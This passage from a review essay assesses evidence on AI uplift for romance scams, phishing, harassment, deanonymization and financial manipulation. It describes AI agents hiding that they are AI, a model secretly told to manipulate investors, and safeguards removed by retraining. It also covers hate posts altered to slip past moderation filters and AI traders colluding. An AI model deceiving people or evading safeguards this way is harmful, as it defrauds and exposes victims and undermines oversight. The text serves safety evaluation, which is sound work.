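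The study also had no web search baseline. Mai and colleagues describe a comparison with "a standard web search baseline" in an abstract on the institute's website, but in the paper they list its absence as a limitation and say that they relied on experts' intuition. The experts may have overestimated what a novice can find, which would hide some uplift, or underestimated how much fraud advice is easy to find online, which would exaggerate it. Researchers could measure the baseline by giving a few dozen people the same 12 questions and a search engine, then scoring their answers with the same rubric.

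No offenders, or volunteers playing them, took part. The three kinds of offender exist only in the wording of the prompts, so unsurprisingly they made little difference to the scores. The same answer could help a beginner a lot but be useless to an organised group that already has a manual. The prompts were also fixed, so they couldn't be adapted to the model's answers. A real user might rephrase a request after a refusal, ask about a confusing step or switch to another model, and would get more help by doing so. On the other hand, experts refined the prompts, and many beginners wouldn't know to ask such good questions.

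The tests also cover only text, although Mai and colleagues note that much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video. They measure information and materials, which may not be what fraudsters lack most. Gressel and colleagues studied a division of about 300 people at a compound in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built up their trust. An AI that took over those conversations could save the syndicate a great deal of labour without giving it any new information. Researchers have to test an AI on people to find out whether it can do that.

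### The romance-baiting experiment

Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text with two strangers on WhatsApp for a week. Participants believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person, and the other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup, and software that made its messages look human. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a proxy for the fake investment platform in a real scam.

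According to the paper, 46% of participants installed the app for the AI and 18% did so for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more, with an average rating of 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.31 for the human (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, WIRED). Only one participant worked out unaided that one of the strangers was an AI. When the researchers revealed this, 20 of the 22 could identify which one.

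Gressel and colleagues recruited the human partners at the lead author's university, trained them for six hours over two days and had them take part as one of their regular work duties. The Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen's description of university employees with six hours of training matches the paper. Greenberg, however, writes that the researchers described the human as an expert in romance scams, and the Argentine news site El Destape, which drew on his article, also refers to an expert scammer. The three experts in romance-baiting scams mentioned in the paper reviewed artificial conversations for a separate test of content filters.

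The experiment therefore compares an AI with recently trained beginners. This is a reasonable baseline for someone new to fraud, but it can't show that AI is better than professional fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners had neither months of practice nor the desperation of people forced to do this work. The debaters and canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were much more skilled than these beginners.

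The installation result is also very uncertain. In a group of 22, the percentages correspond to about ten people for the AI and four for the human. The paper calls the difference significant, but its main text gives no p-value. If the two sets of answers are treated as if they came from separate groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 50 percentage points.

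The same 22 people received both requests, so a better test looks only at those who accepted one and refused the other. The result depends on an overlap that the main text doesn't report:

| People who installed only the AI's app | People who installed only the human's app | Two-sided p-value (exact McNemar test) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
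| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The evidence on trust is stronger (P = 0.007), though two of the five scores in the paper, reliableness and trust in online communication, did not differ significantly.

A larger sample would not fix the bias from having the human and the AI recommend different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it claimed to have written. Someone may well agree to try an app a friend made but have no interest in a game, whoever recommends it. The researchers used different apps because two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have still done so without the bias by randomly choosing which app the AI recommended and giving the other to the human.

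The AI was also more available. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and some described it as a good listener. This is an advantage that a real scammer would benefit from too, but an employee doing a work assignment may try less hard than someone who expects to be paid for results. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out, for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to the study. Participants also had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI could keep the attention of a stranger who is free to ignore it.

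Safeguards have changed since the study. Anthropic told Greenberg that it now runs a romance-scam evaluation before every launch, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, whereas they tested the friendly stage that comes first. In their more recent test, Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted to being AI when told that deceiving people was unethical, but Claude never admitted it when someone simply asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case. These tests measure compliance, not whether newer models are better at winning trust.

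### Phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested emails that try to get a particular person to click a link. They recruited 101 people, mostly from universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The links were harmless and led to a survey.

| Email | Share who clicked |
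| --- | --- |
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 54% |
| Written by AI, then checked and edited by humans | 56% |

This is one of the few studies of these harms that include all three conditions Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. AI hardly changed the click rate for an expert, with an uplift ratio of 56/54, or about 1.04. For someone who would otherwise have sent ordinary spam, AI alone more than quadrupled the click rate.

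The AI matched the experts' click rate, but with about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those 11, 72% clicked, which leaves about five clicks from the other 13 emails, or 38%. If the error attracted clicks, the experts would have done worse than the AI without it. With so few emails, the gap between 72% and 38% could also be chance.

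Heiding and colleagues argue that AI matters mainly because it saves time. Their economic model is, in simplified form,

profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × q − cost per email) / hours per email − hourly wage

Here q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. With a payoff of $136 and a q of 2.35%, an email earns about $1.73 on average if an expert writes it and $1.72 if the AI does. But the researchers allow 30 minutes of work for the expert's email and one minute for the AI's. At average US wages, the expert therefore loses about $31 an hour and the person running the AI makes about $66.

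These profits are rough estimates. The value of q comes from legitimate online marketing, because nobody has a credible figure for fraud. The 30 minutes are based on researching each person and writing to them individually, which took the researchers about 34 minutes when they tried it on four people. But the experts' email in the experiment was a more general one about a research project, designed to suit people in many fields. A fraudster could write such an email once and send it to thousands of people at a tiny cost per person. Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would work as well on a larger and more varied group, but they didn't test this.

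AI can also help defenders. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious a set of emails looked, it flagged about 97% of the phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that a filter based on the model would rarely block legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still flag none of the 18 about one time in 20.

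### Voice phishing

Some of the same researchers then studied fraudulent phone calls in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026). They mainly wanted to know how readily people would comply with a caller whose voice came from an AI model. About 4,100 US adults each heard a recording or read a transcript of a call. The five scams included a bank-card problem, a request for a donation and a relative in distress. The researchers used six AI voice systems as well as human callers.

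Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The figure reached 36% in the relative-in-distress scenario, where the caller used a cloned voice. Neither figure measures uplift, because neither is compared with the rate for human callers. Human callers also did well in some scenarios, such as the donation request (33%). The best AI voices received ratings similar to human ones, and occasionally slightly higher, so U per call is probably close to 1 for those voices and below 1 for weaker ones.

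The large sample makes this study much more precise than the other two, but its outcome is further from real fraud. Participants said what they would do, and nobody asked them for money. Counting people who said they "might" comply raises the rate. Participants may also have found the cloned voice of somebody else's sister less convincing than they would find a clone of their own sister's, and a person who panics during a real call may behave quite differently from someone calmly filling in a survey. Participants listened to a recording, so the study doesn't test whether an AI could keep a suspicious person on the line.

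As with the emails, the researchers conclude that the main danger is cheap automation rather than unusual persuasiveness. They estimate that a human caller would lose about $27 an hour at US wages, while the most profitable AI systems would make between $1 and $3. That profit could disappear if real people complied slightly less often than the researchers assume, although falling prices would increase it.

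The wage in these calculations is part of the baseline, and it varies widely between offenders. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers are still cheaper than model access. An AI that greatly cuts costs for a lone fraudster in the US may therefore offer little to a syndicate that uses forced labour, at least until police raids make the compounds harder to run.

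## Harassment and doxxing

Harassment is abusive behaviour aimed at a particular person, such as threats, insults or unwanted sexual messages, and it usually continues over time. Doxxing means publishing private information about someone, such as their home address or the name behind an anonymous account, often so that other people can harass them too. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research figures showing that roughly 40% of American adults have experienced online harassment, and 25% describe it as severe.

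Unlike a fraudster, a harasser doesn't need the target to cooperate, and almost anyone can write an insult. AI could still help a harasser send more messages, tailor them to the target, get them past moderation, or identify an anonymous target. No controlled trial measuring how much AI helps harassers has turned up among research preprints, though a developer or platform may have run one privately.

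### One message, a campaign or distress

The phishing experiments could count clicks, but harassment has no obvious equivalent. A single message is the easiest thing to score, but its meaning depends on what came before it. "I saw you at the station today" is friendly from a colleague but frightening from a stranger who has already written fifty times. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a classifier that uses the surrounding conversation and detected harassment better than two baseline classifiers.

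A harassment campaign can involve many senders who may each write only once. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that journalists received 19,253 antisemitic tweets during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Counting messages measures the scale of such harassment, but it makes a thousand repeated insults look worse than one post containing the target's address.

Distress is the measure closest to the actual harm, but it varies from person to person, and researchers can't ethically cause it to measure it. Even people who aren't the target disagree about severity. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that volunteers rating the harmfulness of requests to an AI disagreed more about requests in the middle-to-high range of harm than about milder ones.

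The choice of unit can determine whether a trial finds uplift. Suppose AI lets a harasser send three times as many messages, each as unpleasant as before. The uplift ratio U is then 3 for the number of messages per campaign and 1 for the unpleasantness of each message. If the target blocks the sender after the first few messages, U may also be close to 1 for distress.

### The Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark

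Padhi and colleagues built a benchmark that tests conversations instead of single messages. In each conversation of up to ten turns, one language model plays a harasser with an explicit goal and another plays the victim. The opening message comes from synthetic conversations based on real Instagram and Twitter posts. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both well behind current models. They also tried several ways of weakening the models' safeguards, including further training on abusive conversations.

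An LLM judge labelled each turn as a refusal or as one of eight kinds of abuse: hostile language ("flaming"), insults, threats or blackmail, cursing or exclusion, sexual harassment, attacks on race, culture or sexuality, attacks on intelligence, and flooding (bombarding someone with messages). The success rate below is the share of attempts that produced harassment.

| Model | Success rate | Refusal rate |
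| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, given only a role and a goal | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| Llama, after further training | 96.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini, given only a role and a goal | 39.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini, after further training | 99.4% | 5.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of 1–2% for both models after the extra training, but the detailed results show 4.7% to 5.7% for Gemini.

The benchmark also measures escalation. Between the first and fifth turns, the share of insulting turns rose from 42% to 68% for the retrained Llama but fell from about 41% to 13% for the original. A single-turn test would have found almost no difference between them. Gemini became more insulting over the conversation with or without the extra training.

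The "baseline" in Padhi and colleagues' study is an AI given only a role and a goal. Nobody wrote messages by hand for comparison, so the results show how readily the models comply and how their abuse develops, not how much they would add to what a harasser can already do. Insults were the most common abuse from the retrained Llama, but harassers need the least help with these because, as the researchers note, insults and flaming take little knowledge or planning.

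Automation would probably help harassers most with flooding, but the harasser and victim models take turns, so the harasser can't send a barrage of messages. The judge found flooding in at most 6.2% of conversations in any condition. Because the victim is a language model, its replies are poor evidence of how distressing the messages would be to a person.

Other tests that include harassment, such as AgentHarm, have no human baseline either. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 harassment tasks among 300 for agents that operate a computer. The user's instructions look harmless, and the harm becomes apparent only as the agent works. Two versions of an open model, EvoCUA, did the harmful thing in all 12. This is worrying for people who use such agents innocently, but it provides even less evidence about what a deliberate harasser would gain.

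### Speed and moderation in HateBench

HateBench measures speed, which is closer to what a harasser cares about in practice. Shen and colleagues first tested how well automated filters recognise hateful AI-written text about 34 identity groups, such as religions and nationalities. They then simulated hate campaigns, in which software alters AI-written posts so that a filter lets them through. The claim that hate campaigns could become 13 to 21 times faster comes from comparing two automated ways of altering the posts. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

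| Filter | Slower procedure | Faster procedure | Speed gain per attempt | Speed gain per post that gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective (Google) | 37.9 s, 96.6% succeed | 2.8 s, 47.1% succeed | 13 times | 6.5 times |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 60.8 s, 97.4% succeed | 2.9 s, 32.7% succeed | 21 times | 7 times |
| TweetHate (open-source) | 1.8 s, 97.5% succeed | 2.0 s, 49.6% succeed | 0.9 times | 0.4 times |

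The headline range covers only the two commercial filters. Against those, the faster procedure failed much more often, so it was only six or seven times faster per successful post. Against TweetHate, which the researchers ran on their own computer, it was slower.

More importantly, the figure of 13 to 21 times is relative to another automated procedure, so it is not an estimate of uplift over a human harasser. Shen and colleagues say, plausibly, that automation greatly reduces the manual effort of a hate campaign, but they didn't time anyone writing or disguising posts by hand.

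Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and confirmed its main findings. But they found that the timings depend heavily on how quickly the filter's owner answers requests. The slower procedure needs about 329 requests to Perspective per post. With free access, which allows one request a second, that takes about five and a half minutes instead of 38 seconds, so the speed gain would be far larger than 13 times. They also found that success rates averaged about six percentage points lower on a new random sample of posts, partly because OpenAI's filter would have let 5% of the original posts through unaltered.

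Shen and colleagues compared AI text with human text in one respect, which was how accurately moderation filters classified it. They scored the filters with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. Perspective scored 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.62 on text from GPT-4 and 0.68 on posts by people. Most filters did better on AI text than on human text, and Becker and colleagues found the same, so unaltered AI text has no clear advantage in getting past moderation. Perspective's low score on GPT-4 text comes partly from false alarms, which don't help a harasser. It correctly cleared only 46% of GPT-4's harmless posts, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's.

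Becker and colleagues also tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no hateful text in 1,836 attempts each, even with jailbreaks. A small open model from Mistral produced it in 1,253, and a harasser can use that model instead. Both studies concern hatred of groups, however, so they don't show whether AI can tailor abuse to one person.

### Linking anonymous accounts to people

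Research on identifying people offers a clearer comparison with older technology. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with a statistical method adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film profiles. They measured each method's recall (the share of people it identified correctly) at a fixed precision (the share of its guesses that were right).

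In the main experiment, each method tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked the two accounts themselves, so the researchers could check the matches without exposing anyone. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before testing. In two further experiments, they split each Reddit user's posts into two sets and tried to match the sets. The table gives recall at 99% precision.

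| Task | Older method | LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| One person's posts in different film communities | 0% | 2.8% |
| One person's earlier and later posts, a year apart | close to 0% | about a third |

In the first row, U is about 450, but the older method's 0.1% is one person out of 987. The upper end of the confidence interval for that figure is 0.6%, which would make U about 75.

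The older method is also a weak baseline here because it was designed for structured data such as film ratings. A simpler AI search, which ranked accounts by similarity without reasoning about them, found 4.4% of people at the same precision. U is about 10 against that baseline.

Without an LLM, a doxxer would realistically search by hand. Lermen and colleagues say that LLMs rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is in cost. In one experiment, they gave an AI agent with web access anonymised descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. It correctly identified 226 of them and got 25 wrong, for $1 to $4 each. The researchers say this could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time one. Giving investigators the same descriptions would provide that baseline without exposing anyone who had tried to stay anonymous.

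The main experiment was also easier than real doxxing, because every person had an account to find. Lermen and colleagues show how precision changes when some don't:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the share of searches in which a match exists, and TPR is recall. FMR is how often the method picks the wrong account when a match exists, and FPIR is how often it picks any account when there is none. With invented values of 50% for recall and 1% for each error rate, precision is 98% if every search has a match, 83% if one in ten does, and 33% if one in a hundred does. Each wrong answer could expose a stranger to harassment. A more cautious attacker can reduce these errors by making fewer guesses. The researchers estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, LLMs could still find about 9% of the people who have one, at 90% precision.

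Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than people who are hiding. They did not test whether AI helps someone find a home address. Many targets of harassment already use their real names, so linking accounts would do little to help their harassers.

### What a harassment trial would need

In Schmidt and Koch (2026), *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, ten people wrote counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts), first by themselves and then with an AI tool. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher, but the average time per reply rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes. The study is tiny and everyone used the AI second, but it is a good reason to measure time instead of assuming that AI saves it.

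Other studies have larger designs. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) reports 1,022 observations across four writing conditions, including one without AI. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) describes a study in which raters compared comments written by people, by people with AI, and by AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend these three conditions.

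A harassment trial could randomly assign adults to two groups and give them an hour to write harassing messages to a fictional person with an invented profile. They would not send the messages. The baseline group could write by hand, search the web and paste from templates, since harassers can already do all of this. The second group would also have a helpful-only model. In a third condition, the model would work alone.

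Consenting raters would read the messages in place of a victim. *Attention* (2026) offers a precedent, since its 34 participants agreed to watch simulated cyberbullying of fictional characters and could withdraw at any time. Several people should rate each message, because raters will often disagree, and none of them should know which group wrote it. They should also rate each writer's hour of messages as a whole, to capture the effect of repetition. An LLM judge would be a poor substitute, since the one Padhi and colleagues used tended to rate conversations as less severe than people did.

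The trial would record three outcomes: the time per message, the share of messages that raters consider both abusive and specific to the target, and the share that get past a private copy of a platform's moderation system. Raters need to check that messages are still abusive because the changes that get a message past a filter can also make it harmless. In HateBench, the most successful procedure altered posts to get them past Perspective, but in a small sample of the posts that got past, about a quarter were no longer hateful or no longer attacked the same group.

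If t is the time per message in minutes, p the share that are personal and abusive, and s the share that survive moderation, then

effective messages per hour = (60 / t) × p × s

This assumes that personal messages are as likely to survive as others. The numbers below are invented, and we assume the trial is large enough to rule out chance.

| Group | t | p | s | Effective messages per hour | U |
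| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: by hand and with templates | 5 | 60% | 50% | 3.6 | – |
| With AI, result A | 1 | 75% | 40% | 18 | 5 |
| With AI, result B | 1 | 60% | 10% | 3.6 | 1 |

Result A counts as uplift. The AI messages get past moderation slightly less often, but people write them so much faster that five times as many personal messages get through.

In result B, people again write five times as fast, but this does not count as uplift because no more messages would reach the target than without AI. The filter catches most of the AI-assisted messages, perhaps because the model repeats the same phrases. A harasser who found a way around the filter could turn result B into result A, so researchers would have to repeat the moderation test as filters and evasion methods change.

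## Economic manipulation

Economic manipulation uses deception or hidden influence to change what people do with their money or how a market sets prices. A manipulator might steer one person's financial choice, for example towards an investment that pays the manipulator a commission, or set off mass behaviour such as a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. They might also distort a market through false signals, such as fake orders and reviews, or through collusion, in which sellers who should compete keep prices high together.

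Google DeepMind has tested whether AI can steer people's financial choices, using randomised experiments with a baseline. The evidence on bank runs set off by AI-written rumours is a survey that asked people what they would do. Researchers have tested whether AI traders collude in simulated markets, but those tests did not include a person using the AI to cause harm.

### Google DeepMind's investment task

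The finance experiments are part of Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study, which compared two versions of Gemini 3 Pro against one-sided cards. The researchers told 3,309 people in the UK, the US and India that they were testing an AI investment platform. Participants divided a notional sum ($1,000 in the US) between two invented funds, aiming for the most profit over five years.

In the UK and the US, the safer fund held 500 of the world's largest companies. According to its description, it might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one. The riskier fund held newer companies in fields such as robotics and space exploration, and might gain or lose 25% or more.

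Participants then either talked to the AI, which argued for one of the funds, or read six cards written in the style of analysts' opinions. Three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. Afterwards, participants divided the money again, and the researchers locked that decision.

Participants could then ask to discuss their strategy with a professional adviser and apply it to their own finances. British and American participants received an extra bonus of £1 or $1, which they could keep or stake on the locked strategy. The researchers told them they would run the strategy through a replay of past market data. The stake would double if the strategy gained more than 5%, halve if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. No replay took place, and participants learned this only afterwards.

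The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper. A participant "switched" if most of their money moved to the fund that the AI or cards promoted. They "concentrated" if they already favoured that fund and moved at least half of their remaining money into it.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio, AI told to manipulate against cards (95% interval) |
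| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Concentrated | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |

Both versions of the AI significantly outperformed the cards on every outcome except requests for an adviser. Telling the AI to manipulate made it significantly better at getting people to concentrate their money, but not at getting them to switch or to stake the bonus.

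The odds ratio of 4.76 doesn't mean that almost five times as many people concentrated their money. With the AI told to manipulate, 316 people did so and 328 did not, while with the cards 99 did and 489 did not:

odds ratio = (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) ≈ 4.76

The shares are 49.1% and 16.8%, so the uplift ratio U is about 2.9 and the difference is 32 percentage points. Both are large for a short conversation.

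### Why finance showed the strongest effects

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people engage with the technical details more deeply than cards did. If so, part of the effect comes from explanation, which is not manipulative in itself. The experiments had no group in which the AI explained both funds without favouring either, which would have shown how large that part is.

The cards were also unusually weak in finance. The AI told to manipulate strengthened views less often in finance than in policy or health. Finance has the largest odds ratio for this outcome only because the finance cards strengthened views 17% of the time, compared with 47% for the policy cards. If the finance cards had done as well as the policy cards, the odds ratio would have been about 1.1 instead of 4.76. People have often heard that they should spread their savings, so they may resist cards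 that recommend putting nearly everything into one fund.

The switching result is better evidence that the AI was more effective in finance. The cards changed the minds of 35% of opponents in finance and 31% in policy, which was not a significant difference, but the AI told to manipulate changed the minds of 65% in finance and 49% in policy. As with the invented supplements, people may not have held these preferences strongly.

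### Whether anyone was worse off

Switching from one legal fund to another is not harmful in itself. The riskier fund might suit someone saving for retirement in 40 years but be a poor choice for someone who needs the money next year. The published counts also combine people steered towards the safer fund with people steered towards the riskier one. If good and bad years were equally likely, the funds' descriptions imply an average return of about 3% a year for the safer fund and roughly zero for the riskier one, so steering someone towards the safer fund was arguably sound advice.

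The bonus outcome is even weaker evidence of harm. By the same descriptions, £1 staked entirely on the safer fund would become £2 in a good year and stay at £1 in a bad one, so the stake couldn't lose money. On the riskier fund it would become £2 or 50p, an average of £1.25 if both were equally likely. The AI therefore made people more willing to take what looked like a good bet. The paper's definition of this outcome also doesn't require the strategy to favour the fund the AI promoted.

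Participants' ratings of the AI are more worrying. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who talked to the version told to manipulate rated it 3.47 on average for being balanced and objective, and 3.82 for putting the best decision for them first. Neither was true, so many of them apparently didn't notice that it was steering them. This is evidence of process harm, which doesn't depend on how the investment turns out.

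A clearer test of outcome harm would use two funds with identical holdings, one with higher fees. Participants who moved money to the more expensive fund would lose a measurable amount, which the researchers could refund. A human salesperson working on commission would be a realistic baseline.

### False stories about a bank

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of whether AI-written rumours could cause a bank run. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025), they used generative AI to make false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 UK residents. After seeing the material, 33.6% said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27.2% said "somewhat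 likely".

Neither of these outlets mentions a control group, nor does Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). A group that saw no rumour would show how many people were thinking of moving their money anyway. To measure uplift, the study would also need a group that saw a human-written rumour. Human-written posts may already be enough to fuel a bank run, since social media helped fuel the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours.

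The researchers estimate that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. According to Tech Monitor, they projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, that comes to about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also share the story.

Of every 1,000 people surveyed, 608 said they were likely to move their money, and the projection assumes that two-thirds of them would do it. Nobody in the survey had to move any money. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, far fewer people gave up any of their bonus than signed a petition, which suggests that commitment drops quickly when it costs money. The projection also assumes that people who scroll past an advert respond like people whom a researcher has asked to look at it, and that each person moves a whole average balance. The OECD's incident monitor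 classes the study as a hazard rather than an incident because no bank run occurred (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025).

Ordinary account holders may also be the wrong people to ask. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) cites payments data showing that 22 American banks suffered run-like outflows in March 2023. A small number of large depositors drove those runs, which hit banks with weak finances. A company treasurer with millions above the insured limit has much more reason to act on a rumour than someone with £8,267.

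A controlled survey is feasible. *Messaging after a Bank Failure*, a registered plan for an experiment on depositors in the US and Canada, randomly assigns people to one of three government messages or to a control condition in which the government stays silent. It tests messages meant to stop a panic, but researchers could use the same design to test false stories, provided they told participants the truth immediately afterwards.

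### AI traders and fake reviews

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tests whether AI sellers collude in a simulated continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and trade when two offers match. According to a review, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the sellers tended to collude more when they could communicate directly. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model and with instructions about oversight or urgency.

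These comparisons are all between AI sellers, so they don't show whether AI makes collusion worse. Human sellers with a private chat channel might fix prices too. A human-only auction with the same channel would provide the missing baseline.

The review also describes work by Dou and colleagues (2025) on trading programs that learn by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would in a competitive market, without communicating or being told to collude. In some markets, the threat of punishment by the other programs deterred each one from trading more competitively. In others, the programs all learned to react too little to new information, which raised their profits even when prices were otherwise efficient. The work does not compare the programs' profits with those of human traders.

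Uplift is an awkward measure for this result because nobody set out to do wrong. Uplift would apply if a firm deliberately chose software it knew would collude. A trial could then compare the firm's extra profit with what its human traders could make by colluding.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compares LLM agents with humans in double auctions. It measures how closely each market approaches its competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell. The LLM markets converged worse than the human markets. The paper doesn't test manipulation, but its result affects how to interpret tests of collusion. Prices among AI traders may be too high because the traders are inept, so a high price alone doesn't prove that they colluded.

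Research on trading agents covers false signals less well. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading systems, describes flash crashes (price collapses that reverse within minutes) and unspoken collusion as plausible risks but does not measure them. We found no trial testing whether AI helps someone move a share price with false news or fake orders, though trading firms and regulators may have run their own.

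The same is true of a trial that compares AI-written fake reviews with ones by paid human writers. The closest evidence is from Google DeepMind's health experiments, where the invented reviews on the cards changed preferences at least as often as the AI that only had a hidden goal. Fake reviews can therefore change preferences as often as a conversation with a chatbot, at least for unfamiliar products.

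AI's main benefit to someone selling a bad product would probably be volume. A trial could follow the harassment design from the previous section, replacing the platform's filters with a shop's, and also measure how much shoppers in a mock shop spend as a result.

### Substitutes for a live market

Harm to a market is harder to score than harm to one investor because it depends on how people react to each other. A bank, for example, lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If a rumour makes depositors expect others to withdraw, it makes sense for them to withdraw first, even if they know the rumour is false.

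Suppose that all deposits are the same size and a bank can repay 20% of them before it has to sell assets at a loss. If a human-written rumour makes 5% of depositors withdraw and an AI-written one makes 15% withdraw, U is 3 but the bank survives both. If the figures are 15% and 22%, U is only about 1.5, but the AI-written rumour forces the bank to sell assets at a loss and may start a run. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the average effect per person without a model of the bank.

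Testing on a live market would be unethical, since the losses would fall on people who never agreed to take part. The results would also be hard to interpret, because prices move for many reasons and researchers can't rerun the same day without the manipulation.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated bank runs with an LLM playing each depositor. Each depositor sees information about the bank and other depositors' posts, decides whether to withdraw, and may also post. The researchers based the network of depositors on Twitter activity from March 2023 and compared the LLM's decisions with those of people in laboratory experiments. When they reran the simulation with the bank's finances held fixed, more connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster.

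Rajan and Ruaño describe this as a proof of concept and not a calibrated forecast. The model reproduced the order in which banks failed in 2023, but this is a weak check because the scenario's three banks can fail in only six possible orders. *Bank Run, Interrupted* also uses simulated depositors. It shows them a viral panic post and finds that direct, personalised reassurance from the bank reduces their intention to withdraw.

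In both simulations, AI plays the depositors, not the person spreading the rumour, so neither measures uplift. Researchers could estimate it by running the same simulation with no rumour, a human-written rumour and an AI-written one. As with IO Factory, the estimate would depend on whether simulated people react as real ones do. LLM markets converge poorly, so a trick that fools LLM traders might not fool human ones.

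Historical replay, in which an AI trades against recorded prices, avoids the need for simulated traders, but recorded prices can't respond to the AI's orders. Even a huge fake order meant to push up a share price would leave the price in the replay unchanged. A model may also have learned from its training data what happened next. Replay can test whether a small trader's strategy would have made money, and past crises can help to check a simulator, but neither shows how much a manipulator could move a market.

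A laboratory market with human traders would be a better substitute. Volunteers would trade an invented asset for small amounts of real money, knowing that someone might try to mislead them. Researchers would randomly assign each market a human manipulator without AI, a human manipulator with AI, an AI acting by itself, or no manipulator. They could measure how far the price moved from the asset's known value and how much the other traders lost. Each market would count as one observation however many people traded in it, so the trial would need many markets.

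## How reliable the scores are

A scam script or a manipulative message has no correct answer to check it against, whereas a biologist can see whether cells have grown and a hacking challenge ends when someone finds the hidden text. Researchers therefore rely on four kinds of scorer, each of which can verify something different.

| Scorer | Can check | Can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain experts | Whether a plan resembles real ones and what it leaves out | Whether it would work, or what a novice would have found without AI |
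| Crowd raters | How a message strikes ordinary people | Whether its claims are true or its method sound |
| LLM judges | Whether thousands of texts meet written criteria | Whether the criteria capture the harm |
| The target's own behaviour | Whether someone clicked, paid or changed their mind | Why they did it, or whether it harmed them |

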